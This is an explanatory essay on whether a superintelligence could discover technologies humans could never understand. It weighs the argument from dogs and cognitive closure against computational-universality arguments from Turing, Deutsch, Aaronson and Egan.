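# Could there be technologies that humans cannot understand and a superintelligence could discover?

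## The question, and what "incomprehensible" could mean

Humans may one day build a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It would presumably discover new technologies. A technology here is any repeatable way of producing a practical effect, whether a device, material, drug, algorithm or procedure. Philosophers, physicists, computer scientists and science-fiction writers disagree about whether humans could understand all of these technologies, partly because they use "understand" in different senses.

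Could a superintelligence build technologies that people could live among but no human could ever understand? The usual analogy is with a dog, which may ride in cars and hear its owner's voice over a telephone but will never understand the differential equations that engineers used to design them. The Santa Fe Institute, summarising an essay by its professor David Wolpert, gives the simpler example that a dog probably cannot comprehend that people made the can around its food out of processed rock.

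### Where the question came from

Philosophers of mind came to this question without thinking about machines. Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that any finite thinking system has a built-in structure that limits what it can represent, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Noam Chomsky used the word "mysteries" for problems whose answers are natural but beyond the reach of the human capacity for science. Colin McGinn used the term "cognitive closure" for cases where a kind of mind cannot grasp a property or a theory because of the ways it forms concepts. *The end of science* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) reviews all of these arguments and rejects their pessimism, mainly because humans think with tools and with each other.

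The link to technology came from people who were thinking about machines. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, so people would never need to invent anything else. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, wrote in a 1983 piece for *Omni* magazine that once such minds were created, the world would "pass far beyond our understanding" (quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry). He developed the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, and added that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

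Vinge's essay contains two different worries about comprehension. The first is about prediction. He reported that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", and that their most careful extrapolations ended in something they could not know. Such failures of prediction are ordinary. SF Encyclopedia records that some commentators suggest earlier versions of our own culture could not have predicted the networked present either. But a Victorian engineer who woke up today could learn how a mobile phone works, even if he could not have predicted it.

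Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would involve more than speed, though he found it hard to say exactly what. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of such thinking would yield a single human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence had considered only the weak kind.

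### Six claims behind one word

The claim that humans cannot understand a technology may mean any of six things, and a technology can be incomprehensible in only one of these senses.

The weakest claim is that humans could not invent the technology. Plenty of people who have passed a calculus course understand calculus, though almost none of them could have invented it. If a superintelligence only finds things that people would have missed, and can explain them afterwards, the comparison with the dog does not hold.

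Being unable to use a technology is different from being unable to understand it. In *the place of humans in machine society*, Klee describes his dog Jasper, who cannot operate the sink that supplies his water or open the container that holds his food. This is partly because he has paws. People use microwave ovens without knowing any physics, and an acoustics professor may understand the violin thoroughly but be unable to play a note.

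A person may also be unable to predict what a technology will do. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, pointed out in Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015) that anyone who could foresee Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. So any mind better than one's own will be somewhat unpredictable. But unpredictability is weak evidence of incomprehension, since Deep Blue's engineers knew how the program worked and still could not have named its moves without running it. The results may also be easy to foresee even when the steps are not. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* argues that an observer who has seen what an agent's past actions led to can expect similar results without guessing the next action. A program can also surprise people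 while being less competent than they are, by searching where humans seldom look. And there are some prediction problems that no mind could solve. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* includes the behaviour of the human brain among the domains where even unlimited cognitive ability has limits.

Checking that a technology works is different again. For most devices this is easy, because people can switch them on and see. It is harder when a trial would be slow, dangerous or impossible to repeat. Suppose a superintelligence offers a machine that it says will prevent large earthquakes for a century. Nobody could test that claim just by switching the machine on, and people who cannot follow the reasoning would have to trust the superintelligence.

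Then there is the theory. People might own a technology, run it daily, test it thoroughly and still be unable to state a correct theory of why it works. Deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that lies behind current AI, is close to this condition. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, observes that nobody understands why it works in any way that would let them predict which abilities will emerge at which scale. Humans invented deep learning, use it and can measure how well it does, so the six claims do not form a ladder on which each rung requires the one below. (Nor does the missing theory prove an incapacity. Perhaps nobody has found it yet.)

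Finally, people may have the correct theory without understanding why it is true. Quantum mechanics is the usual example. Physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions, but Richard Feynman, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on quantum theory, thought he could safely say that nobody understands it.

### Having a correct theory and having a feel for it

Most of the confusion comes from the gap between stating a theory and grasping it. Boudry and colleagues use "representational access" to mean being able to state and use a correct theory of something, whether or not it makes intuitive sense. This depends on how well the theory fits the world. They call an intuitive grasp of what the theory says "imaginative understanding", which depends on how well the theory fits a mind.

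Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians can describe one accurately, but it is doubtful that any of them can picture it the way everyone can picture a cube. Counting its parts takes only a little arithmetic. Sliding a square at right angles to itself sweeps out a cube. Each corner and edge of the square appears twice, at the start and end of the slide, and each corner also traces a new edge. The square has 4 corners and 4 edges, so the cube has 2 × 4 = 8 corners and 2 × 4 + 4 = 12 edges. Sliding the cube along a fourth direction, at right angles to the other three, sweeps out a tesseract. The same rule gives it 2 × 8 = 16 corners and 2 × 12 + 8 = 32 edges. The cube's 6 faces appear twice and each of its 12 edges sweeps out another, so the tesseract has 2 × 6 + 12 = 24 square faces. A schoolchild can check these numbers, but doing so doesn't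 make the fourth direction any easier to imagine.

Satellite navigation depends on general relativity, in which massive objects curve four-dimensional space-time. Physicists cannot picture that curvature as easily as they picture an apple falling from a tree, but engineers could still design GPS because they could use the equations. So if a superintelligence's device were incomprehensible only in the sense that nobody could visualise what its theory describes, it would be like GPS in that respect. It would be a new kind of technology if no human could write down or use its correct theory.

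Boudry and colleagues accuse McGinn of confusing a lack of representational access to a theory with bewilderment about its subject. McGinn concludes that the human intellect cannot reach the correct theory of how brains give rise to consciousness, and much of his support is the "feeling of intense confusion" that comes over people who think about it. Such confusion is weak evidence that a theory is out of reach, since quantum theory still bewilders the physicists who use it. The criticism seems right, but it only removes a bad argument for closure and does not show that representational access never fails.

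Imaginative understanding is also not quite the same as seeing why a theory is true. A person can picture continents drifting apart without knowing any reason to believe that they do. A person can also follow a proof line by line and accept the result, but have no intuition for why it had to be true.

### Ignorance and incapacity

A human may fail to understand a machine because nobody has taught them the relevant facts, whereas an animal may be unable to learn them. Yudkowsky gives an example of the first case. If people in the eleventh century wanted to cool a house, they would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces. But they could not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a good solution unless somebody ran the machine or explained it. *Strong uncontainability* gives a fuller version, set in the tenth century, and specifies the missing knowledge, which includes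 the relation of pressure to temperature and how electricity can power a compressor. Even someone who hit on the exact blueprint by luck would not expect it to cool anything.

A tenth-century scholar doesn't know the law of physics behind an air conditioner, but he could learn it. An air conditioner compresses a fluid until it is hot, lets the heat escape outdoors, and then lets the fluid expand, which makes it cold enough to chill the air in the room. With a hand pump and a teacher, the scholar could feel for himself that squeezing air warms it. Electricity would take longer to teach.

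Arthur C. Clarke, the science-fiction writer, wrote in his third law that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. The law describes how a technology looks to someone before anyone explains it, though people sometimes repeat it as if it described a permanent human limit. An air conditioner would seem like magic to someone from the tenth century until they were taught how it works.

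*Strong uncontainability* ends by asking a harder question, whether a machine superintelligence would have powers that nobody could explain to humans even after they had seen them at work, as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee. The article sets aside as trivial the possibility that humans could in principle write down the rules by which another mind operates, work through them step by step on paper, and so simulate a mind that understands. Not everyone would agree that this is trivial. A person who carries out every step of an alien thought may understand none of it, but one of the main arguments against closure starts from the fact that a person can carry out those steps.

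### Whose understanding, with what help, and in how much time

"Humans cannot understand it" could also mean either that no individual can or that humanity as a whole can't. Boudry and colleagues think that probably no single scientist understands all the details behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle that physicists needed an enormous collider to detect, but the scientific community as a whole does. Humanity could likewise understand a technology collectively even if no individual could understand all of it. Some readers will feel that knowledge spread over thousands of people hardly counts as understanding. It won't satisfy anyone who wants the moment of insight, but it may well be enough for repairing a machine or deciding whether to trust it.

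The humans in the question may or may not have scaffolding, which means external aids to thought such as writing, mathematics, computers and other people. Scaffolding extends what people can understand, much as instruments let them study ultraviolet light by converting it into a form they can see. For example, scientists can model the planet's climate with scaffolding, but none could do so unaided. An unaided brain would almost certainly fail to understand some of a superintelligence's technology, but this is not very interesting, since it already fails with the climate.

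The answer depends mostly on whether a technology is closed in principle or out of reach in practice. It is closed in principle if a human mind could not understand it with any amount of time, teaching or external aids. It is out of reach in practice if humans could understand it, but only with more time, memory or effort than they will ever have. For example, an explanation might contain no step harder than school algebra but take ten thousand years to read. Nobody will ever understand the technology it explains, so it could be mistaken for one that is closed in principle. Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at very high speed suggests distinguishing the two cases by asking whether unlimited time would be enough. A human with unlimited time would finish the long explanation, while the dog, if Vinge is right, would make no progress however long it had.

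Boudry and colleagues suggest that researchers who reach the limits of knowledge are more likely to bog down in a swamp than to hit a wall, because each step takes more effort than the last but they never reach a definite point where they have to stop.

### Four positions

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from people answering different versions of the question. The main positions are these:

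- Some technologies are closed to human minds. This is a claim about representational access, and about closure in principle: there are correct theories that humans could not state or use even with every aid. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, leans this way, arguing that human mathematics and science are themselves severely limited.
- Nothing explicable is closed to human minds. The physicist David Deutsch, who calls humans "universal explainers" because he thinks they can create and understand any explanation that any mind can, denies closure in principle outright.
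- The barrier is time and memory, and not the kind of mind. This concerns what is out of reach in practice, and Aaronson gives a version of it in *The Singularity Is Far*, where he grants that humans might be able to follow a superintelligent history only by replaying it in extreme slow motion.
- Tools and shared work keep moving the barrier. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis hold this view, which concerns the representational access of humanity with its scaffolding, and which allows that intuition may lag a long way behind.

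## The argument from dogs: why some technologies may be closed to us

People who think that some technologies are closed to human minds usually start from animals. Their argument has four premises:

1. Dogs benefit from technologies that they do not understand.
2. No amount of teaching would change that.
3. The difference between a dog's brain and a human brain is a finite biological one.
4. Nothing suggests that this is the last such difference, so there could be a mind that differs from ours as ours differs from a dog's.

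If all four are true, such a mind could discover technologies that humans would benefit from but could never be taught to understand.

Almost nobody disputes the first premise. Descartes would have rejected the third, because he thought animals were machines and human thought belonged to a separate substance, but few scientists would now. HuffPost's *Will We Ever Figure It Out?* reports that the British astronomer Martin Rees made the same case with chimpanzees, which he said could not appreciate the issues in quantum mechanics, let alone solve them. An ape's brain weighs just under a pound and a human's about three. Most disagreement is about the second and fourth premises.

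### A dog that finds the fastest route

A dog can behave as if it had solved an equation. In *Do Dogs Know Calculus?* (2003), the mathematician Timothy Pennings describes playing fetch with his corgi, Elvis, at Lake Michigan. Pennings stood at the water's edge and threw a ball into the lake at an angle. Elvis could swim straight to it, or run along the beach until he was level with it and then swim out. Usually he ran part of the way and then swam diagonally.

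Calculus gives the fastest route. Let z be the distance along the beach from Elvis to the point directly opposite the ball, and let x be the distance from that point out to the ball. Suppose Elvis enters the water y metres before he reaches that point. He runs z − y metres at speed r. He then swims the long side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are x and y, at speed s. His total time is

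T(y) = (z − y)/r + √(x² + y²)/s

Entering the water slightly earlier shortens the run and lengthens the swim. At the best entry point these two effects cancel, so the derivative of T is zero:

−1/r + y/(s√(x² + y²)) = 0

This means that y/√(x² + y²) = s/r. Squaring both sides and solving for y gives

y = x / (√(r/s + 1) · √(r/s − 1))

The formula does not contain the distance z, so the best entry point does not depend on how far along the beach the dog starts (as long as z is larger than y). If the dog swims faster than it runs, the formula has no solution, and the dog should jump in at once.

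Pennings timed Elvis over 20 metres of beach and 10 metres of water and averaged the three fastest times for each. Elvis ran at 6.40 metres per second and swam at 0.910, so r/s is about 7.03. The formula then gives y = x / (√8.03 · √6.03), or about 0.144x. If the ball lands 10 metres out, Elvis should enter the water 1.44 metres before he is level with it.

Pennings and Elvis then spent three hours at the lake. After each throw Pennings ran behind Elvis, stuck a screwdriver in the sand where the dog went in, and measured x and y. He got 35 measurements, leaving out a couple of throws on which Elvis jumped straight in and swam the whole way, and judged by eye that they fitted the line well. The average of y/x was 0.167, and on 23 of the 35 throws Elvis went in a little before the point given by the formula.

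The match is close, but easy to achieve. Suppose the ball is 10 metres out and 15 metres along the beach. The best route takes 13.2 seconds. Entering the water at Elvis's average ratio takes about three thousandths of a second longer, and running until he is level with the ball takes only about a tenth of a second longer. Swimming all the way takes 19.8 seconds. So a dog that runs most of the way before it turns will reach the ball nearly as fast as it would on the route calculus gives, however it decides where to turn.

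Perruchet and Gallego (2006) proposed a simpler explanation. They worked with a Labrador called Salsa at a lakeside beach near Nîmes, who also seemed to choose the best route. Science News' *Calculating Dogs* explains their idea that at each moment the dog does whatever brings it closer to the ball fastest. While it runs along the beach, its distance to the ball shrinks at a rate of r·y/√(x² + y²), which falls to zero as the dog draws level. If it swims straight at the ball, the distance shrinks at rate s. The dog should jump in when the two rates are equal, which gives y/√(x² + y²) = s/r, the same condition that came out of the calculus. A dog could follow this rule without knowing the whole route in advance, using only a sense of how fast it was closing in and how fast it could swim.

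Science News also reports that Pennings was not convinced. He threw a stick parallel to the beach while he and Elvis were standing in the water, and Elvis swam to the shore, ran along it and dived back in. A dog that always took the quickest way of getting closer would have swum towards the stick. This seems a good objection to the moment-by-moment rule as a full account of Elvis's choices, but a dog could choose between a few familiar kinds of route without any calculus. Other dogs use simple rules. *How Dogs Navigate to Catch Frisbees* describes an experiment in which two dogs wore cameras on their heads. The dogs moved so that the Frisbee appeared to travel in a straight line at constant speed, a method baseball players also use.

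Elvis's behaviour fits the solution, but he has no concept of the equation. A person who has the equation can work out that the length of the beach makes no difference, what a dog that swam faster than it ran should do, or how the rule would apply to deep snow beside a cleared pavement. Engineers must be able to make inferences like these, and according to premise 1, dogs cannot. The experiment does not test premise 2, because nobody tried to teach Elvis any mathematics.

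### Why teaching might not help

In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) gives a reason for the second premise. He argues that rats cannot learn to run a maze in which the correct turns depend on prime numbers, because no amount of training will give them the concept of a prime. He thinks it is a "truism" that humans have similar limits. The genes that let people grow arms and legs also stop them from growing wings, and he expects that the genes that let people form theories also limit which theories they can form. What counts as a mystery therefore depends on the organism, and a differently built mind might find our mysteries easy and wonder why we could not solve them.

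Human minds almost certainly have some limits, but it is much less obvious that the theory behind any technology lies beyond them. An inborn limit on what a creature can do unaided may not limit what it can eventually work out. People cannot grow wings, but they can build aircraft. Chomsky himself says that humans lack the navigational abilities of ants and bees but can sometimes match them with instruments.

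Fodor (1983) called his thesis that thought has built-in limits "epistemic boundedness". *Epistemic boundedness (1993)* explains that the limit he discusses arises when a mind's concepts cannot express a hypothesis. The article adds that a mind may also be limited in how it can combine its concepts, in which hypotheses it will come up with, and in the machinery it thinks with. If humans merely never come up with the right hypothesis, a superintelligence could tell them what it is. If they lack memory or processing power, the technology may be out of reach in practice but not in principle. Humans would be in the dog's position only if the technology required a concept that nobody could teach them or a combination of concepts that no human could form.

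Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, thought that Chomsky and Fodor faced a difficulty here. Both had emphasized that humans can understand an endless supply of new sentences. Dennett asked why people couldn't then understand the sentences that best express the solutions to the problems Chomsky and Fodor call mysteries. Chomsky gives an answer in his reply to Deutsch's claim that human progress is unbounded. He says an infinite range can still leave things out. English, for example, contains infinitely many sentences, and none of them is Greek. His logic is right, but English speakers can learn Greek, so teaching can remove the limit in his example.

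McGinn's cognitive closure also depends on the kind of mind. McGinn writes in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* that a monkey may be able to grasp things a rat cannot, and that we may be able to grasp things a monkey cannot. A property that is closed to a mind is still real, just as ultraviolet light existed before anyone could detect it.

He illustrates this with an imaginary "Humean mind", named after the philosopher David Hume, in which every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. Such a mind could never form the idea of an atom, because it has never perceived one, so it would be closed to every theory that mentions atoms. It could still notice the things that atoms explain, but they would always puzzle it. McGinn thinks humans are in this position with consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain explains it, but that people cannot find that property by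 looking inward or by studying the brain.

In later work he suggested why. As Boudry and colleagues describe it, McGinn thinks that humans understand things by breaking them into basic elements and finding the laws by which those elements combine, and that conscious states can't be understood this way. If he is right, a mind that did grasp the missing property could presumably build devices that depended on it, and humans could own such a device without ever understanding the theory behind it. Unlike the comparison with dogs, this identifies an area where a technology closed to us might be found, but it depends on a disputed claim about consciousness.

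Dennett accepts that some phenomena may forever defy human understanding, but he objects to McGinn's use of animals. A monkey can't understand a question about electrons, let alone the answer: "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit." Humans, however, do understand the open questions about consciousness. Dennett asks for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question and definitely could never understand its answer. McGinn's Humean mind would qualify, but it is hypothetical.

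Unlike dogs with cars, people who came across a strange machine would ask how it worked. They might still not understand the answer, and there may be more specific questions about the machine that they could not formulate.

In *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, titled after the belief he wants scientists to give up, Rees (2014) suggests that some aspects of reality may need a post-human intellect, as Euclidean geometry is beyond other primates. He anticipates the reply that computers can calculate whatever people cannot, and answers that being able to compute something is not the same as being able to grasp it. Anyone who has learned some geometry can picture a circle from its equation, but nobody could picture the intricate Mandelbrot set from the short algorithm that draws it. Writing earlier in the New Statesman (2010), he expected attempts to understand very complex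 systems, above all the brain, to reach human limits before fundamental physics did. He also thought that computers might make future discoveries by "brute force" instead of insight.

The Mandelbrot set is a poor example of closure, however. People discovered the algorithm, know exactly what it does and can have a computer draw the result, so they have representational access and lack only an intuitive picture. Gravity, one of Chomsky's main historical examples, is a poor example for the same reason. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, and Locke found it inconceivable. Later physicists stopped asking for a world they could conceive of and settled for theories they could understand, and engineers have used Newton's theory very successfully. A dog's trouble with a car is different, because the dog has no theory of the car, not even a counterintuitive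 one.

### What evolution gives reason to expect

Wolpert supports the fourth premise with evidence from evolution as well as the comparison with dogs. He observes that high abstract intelligence has been extremely rare in the history of life. Complexity does not explain this rarity, since eyes and immune systems are also very complicated but common. He thinks the simplest explanation is that the disadvantages of such intelligence usually outweigh its benefits to an organism. Weight for weight, the brain uses more energy than almost any other organ.

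Natural selection should therefore have left humans with only as much brainpower as social omnivores needed on the African savanna. Suppose a complete science of physical reality requires some mental abilities that neither helped anyone survive there nor arose as by-products of abilities that did. Then humans lack those abilities, and human science will never be complete.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on the supposition. Particle physics did not help anyone survive on the savanna either, yet humans worked it out. The abilities it requires must have been by-products of useful ones, and nobody knows how much such by-products allow us to understand. Wolpert acknowledges the problem and asks why what Gödel and Einstein could do so far exceeded what survival required. He thinks one possible answer is a feedback loop in which people built aids to thought and used them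 to build better ones. He suspects that this loop only enlarged the abilities humans started with, without adding new kinds.

Some writers draw the opposite conclusion from the amount of resources brains need. Boudry and colleagues describe the view that humans would never have evolved such demanding brains if those brains had not made the world intelligible. This also goes too far, because a brain that made only the savanna intelligible could have been useful enough to evolve. The resources brains need are a reason not to expect human minds to be perfect, but they give little indication of what those minds cannot do.

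Wolpert also argues that, apart from mass extinctions, the range of kinds of cognition across all species has only grown, so future organisms will probably have kinds that no living species has. That may well be true, but humans already lack some kinds of cognition that other animals have, and can still understand what those kinds achieve. For example, humans cannot find their way by echoes nearly as well as bats can, but they worked out the physics and built sonar.

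Wolpert's remaining arguments are about mathematics. Every mathematical statement and proof people have written is a finite string of symbols from a finite set, and so is every sentence in a human language. He suspects that mathematics has this form because of how humans happen to talk, and that much of reality may not fit it. He also describes hierarchies of idealised computers, in which each computer can answer questions that the ones below it could never answer. For example, no ordinary computer can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, but a machine one level up could.

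These arguments may reveal something about the limits of human science, but they do little to distinguish humans from a superintelligence. A superintelligence running on digital computers would also work with finite strings of symbols, and it would be on the same level of the hierarchy as the computers people already own. Any technology closed to humans for these reasons would therefore be closed to it too. Wolpert's mathematical arguments would matter here only if a superintelligence ran on something very different.

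### Counting the other species

Wolpert's statistical argument treats the other species as a sample. Of the billions that have ever lived, every one lacked some ability needed to understand physical reality fully, since human science contains things that none of its members could grasp. Wolpert uses this sample to guess whether our own species, the only one whose status is unknown, has the same limitation.

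He suggests using Laplace's rule of succession. If all n cases so far have had some property, the rule gives the probability that the next case will have it too as (n + 1)/(n + 2). To derive it, suppose that an unknown fraction p of species are deficient, and that before looking we think every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of finding n deficient species in a row is pⁿ, so finding them makes the larger values of p more credible. Averaging p with these new weights gives

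∫pⁿ⁺¹ dp / ∫pⁿ dp = (1/(n + 2)) / (1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. After one case the answer is 2/3, and after ten it is 11/12. After a billion it falls short of certainty by about one part in a billion.

The rule works only if there is no prior reason to think that the next case differs from the earlier ones. Humans differ in the relevant way because they have language, writing and mathematics. No other species can learn calculus, for example, so the rule would give odds of about a billion to one that humans can't either. Since the rule fails so badly on calculus, it gives little evidence about whether humans could learn the science behind a superintelligence's inventions.

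A fairer sample would contain only species that have language and mathematics. We know of none besides humans, so n is 0 and the rule gives 1/2, which is the assumption we started with. The data are also biased, because each species counts as deficient when humans know something it cannot, and humans could never fail that test. Wolpert calls the argument "admittedly crude", and it probably deserves no weight.

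### Whether minds form a ladder

The comparison with dogs suggests a ladder of intelligence, with dogs on one rung, humans on a higher one and a superintelligence above both. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues there is no such ladder. Nobody has managed to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly thinks intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, and that a mind can be strong in some and weak in others. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly also asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at or near the maximum.

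Humans are clearly not at the maximum in everything. They can keep only a handful of items in mind at once, and Kelly agrees that machines already exceed them in some kinds of thinking. It is harder to say whether humans are at the maximum in the ability to form concepts. Kelly's rejection of the ladder still leaves closure possible. He lists two dozen or so possible kinds of mind, including one that uses quantum computing and whose logic humans cannot understand, though he wouldn't describe it as above us.

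Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weigh them, so they think any single scale of intelligence would be arbitrary. They prefer to ask how familiar a mind is. Dogs think more like us than octopuses do, and AI systems are stranger than either. They suggest that the stranger a mind is, the easier it is for humans to miss what it is doing.

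A program that labels images can mistake one object for another after a change to the picture that no person would notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that these seemingly stupid mistakes came from the programs responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. This is a small example of a machine using information in a way that humans do not, but it is not an example of closure, since the researchers could work out what was happening.

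We can remove the ladder from the argument from dogs by replacing the next rung in its fourth premise with a possible mind that can form concepts humans cannot. McGinn had a similar idea when he compared minds to bodies, which differ in shape as well as size. But we could then conclude less about superintelligence. If minds formed a ladder, we might expect any mind far enough above us to have concepts that were closed to us. Without a ladder, a superintelligence might have such concepts, or it might exceed humans at nearly everything by doing the same kinds of thinking much faster and with far more memory.

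### Whether dogs understand anything at all

Dogs may also be a poor comparison because they don't have explanations of anything. If so, humans differ from dogs in having explanations at all, rather than in understanding more, and a species can gain that ability only once, much as a person can learn to read only once. Extending the comparison downwards raises the same doubt. If a superintelligence is to us as we are to dogs, some animal should be to dogs as dogs are to us, but it is hard to name one. Fish, for example, don't seem to find dogs puzzling. Aaronson also rejects the comparison with dogs, for reasons that are part of the argument from universality.

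This objection is stronger than the one about ladders because it explains why the gap between dogs and humans is so large without implying another gap above us. It also fits Dennett's remark about the monkey.

Defenders of the argument can reply by pointing to differences among humans. Many people with intellectual disabilities can talk, ask questions and follow explanations, so they have the abilities that are supposed to separate us from dogs. Yet some of them would probably never learn quantum field theory, however patient the teacher. Some students learn to carry out each step of an algebraic procedure but never manage to use it on a problem that looks unfamiliar. Understanding therefore seems to come in degrees even among those who have it. If different people reach their limits at different points, it would be surprising if the cleverest had no limit.

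The reply has some force, but there is another explanation for these cases. A person may fail to learn quantum field theory because they can't concentrate for long enough or keep enough in mind, rather than because they can't form a concept. Understanding may also have a threshold that lies within the human range. Paper can make up for a poor memory, but it is little help to someone who can't reliably get from one line of symbols to the next. If there is such a threshold, it would not be surprising if people above it had no further limit in principle.

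McGinn makes two comparisons of his own, and neither settles the matter. He says we may be like five-year-olds trying to understand relativity, but some five-year-olds grow up to be physicists. He also asks us to imagine someone claiming that everything was knowable to the Cro-Magnons, the early Europeans of the last ice age. But Cro-Magnons were anatomically modern humans who didn't have thousands of years of other people's work to learn from. A Cro-Magnon child who grew up today could probably learn relativity as well as anyone else.

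A better test would be to give people who fail at a subject far more time, notes and teaching than anyone normally gets. If they kept improving for as long as the help continued, they had probably been limited by time and memory. If they stopped improving, and different people stopped at different points, that would support the view that some people cannot understand some explanations. It would also make it more likely that there are explanations no human can understand.

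## The argument from universality: why nothing explicable may be closed to us

If understanding has a threshold and humans are above it, there may be no second threshold between humans and a superintelligence. Deutsch, Aaronson and the science-fiction writer Greg Egan defend versions of this idea, and all three start from a fact about computers. Very simple machines cannot solve some problems however long they run, but a machine that passes a fairly low threshold can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given enough time and memory. This property is called computational universality.

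### What makes a machine universal

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described what is now called a Turing machine. It has an endless paper tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, the rules specify what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next.

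Suppose the tape holds some a's followed by some b's, and we want to know whether there are equally many of each. A machine can find out by crossing off one a and one b at a time, and it needs only three states:

| State | Reads a | Reads b | Reads X | Reads blank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a | Write X, move right, switch to Find b | Stop: no | Move right | Stop: yes |
| Find b | Move right | Write X, move left, switch to Return | Move right | Stop: no |
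| Return | Move left | (never happens) | Move left | Move right, switch to Find a |

The machine starts in the state Find a, with its head on the leftmost letter. Given aabb, it crosses off two pairs, finds nothing left and outputs yes. Given aab, it crosses off one pair and then the second a, reaches blank paper while searching for another b, and outputs no.

A finite automaton is a simpler machine that has states and rules but cannot write. It reads the letters once, from left to right. No finite automaton can do this job for every length of tape. If we feed an automaton with ten states every run of a's from none to ten, at least two of those eleven runs must leave it in the same state. If these are the runs of four and seven, it must give the same answer when we add four b's to each, although the right answer is yes for the first and no for the second. An automaton with more states fails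 in the same way on longer runs. A Turing machine succeeds because it can write on its tape and go back to read what it wrote.

A single Turing machine can do the work of all the others, without the kind of step up in power that separates Turing machines from finite automata. The table above is a list, so we can write it on a tape as a string of symbols. We write beside it the contents of the original machine's tape, a mark showing where its head is, and a note of its current state. A second machine then repeatedly reads the marked symbol and the note, finds the matching entry in the list, changes the symbol, moves the mark and updates the note. This routine is the same whatever list we wrote down. The second machine may need thousands of steps to imitate one step of the first, but it gets the same answers. Extra tapes or parallel processors make a machine faster, but a universal machine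 like this one can imitate those too.

Universality is also easy to achieve. In the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, each square of a grid turns on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on. Egan mentions in *Permutation City*, a set of notes on his novel of that name, that even this can mimic any computation. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch says that his washing machine contains a universal computer, because it became cheaper to program a general-purpose chip than to build a circuit that could only run washing machines.

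Mathematicians can define more powerful machines, such as the ones in Wolpert's hierarchies, but whether anyone could build one depends on physics. *Computability and Turing Machine*, an encyclopedia entry, describes Deutsch's way of linking the two subjects. If a real physical process and an idealised Turing machine were each sealed in a box, nobody could tell from the outputs which was which. Deutsch told Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files II*, that visitors from Alpha Centauri could have computers with more speed and memory than ours, but not ones that could compute things ours can't, unless quantum theory is wrong. The same limit would apply to a superintelligence.

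### Three versions of the argument

Aaronson's version is the most modest. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he accepts that superintelligent AI is possible, but he has trouble with the idea that we could understand it no better than dogs understand us. He compares this with expecting that some model of computation lies as far beyond Turing machines as they lie beyond finite automata, which we know to be a mistake. A human who thought ten thousand times as fast as we do would be impressive, but we could follow him by replaying everything in extreme slow motion. At that ratio, an hour of his thought would take us nearly fourteen months and a day would take 27 years. (Aaronson also guessed in 2008 that human-level AI was many centuries or millennia away. Events have overtaken that guess, but his argument about comprehension does not depend on it.)

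This is a good reply to the fourth premise of the argument from dogs, because it gives a clear case of a huge gap with no similar gap above it. But it doesn't show that minds are like computers in this respect. It also assumes that a superintelligence would differ from us mainly in speed, which Vinge doubted when he imagined a dog's mind running very fast.

Egan makes the claim about minds explicit in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). He says his 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that "something broadly similar" is true of minds and what they can understand, and that humans crossed the threshold when they mastered abstract reasoning. Billion-year-old aliens would have plenty to tell us, he says, but we could come to understand all of it with enough patience and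 a very large notebook. This goes further than Aaronson, whose slow-motion viewers might follow events without understanding the science behind them. Egan's humans need no aid but paper, so he is denying closure in principle for people as they are now.

Deutsch's version is the strongest, and he separates hardware from explanation. In *David Deutsch*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Patel asked him why AIs wouldn't be fundamentally more intelligent than humans. Deutsch answered that brains are universal computers, so their hardware is limited only in speed and memory, and people could extend both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking.

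Deutsch also considers whether some ideas might need a special piece of brain. If love depended on one, that piece would be connected to the rest of the brain by ordinary electrical signals and chemicals. A person born without it could still feel love if an artificial device worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust. He thinks the same is true of mathematical insight, so no other creature could have a mental component that we could never acquire.

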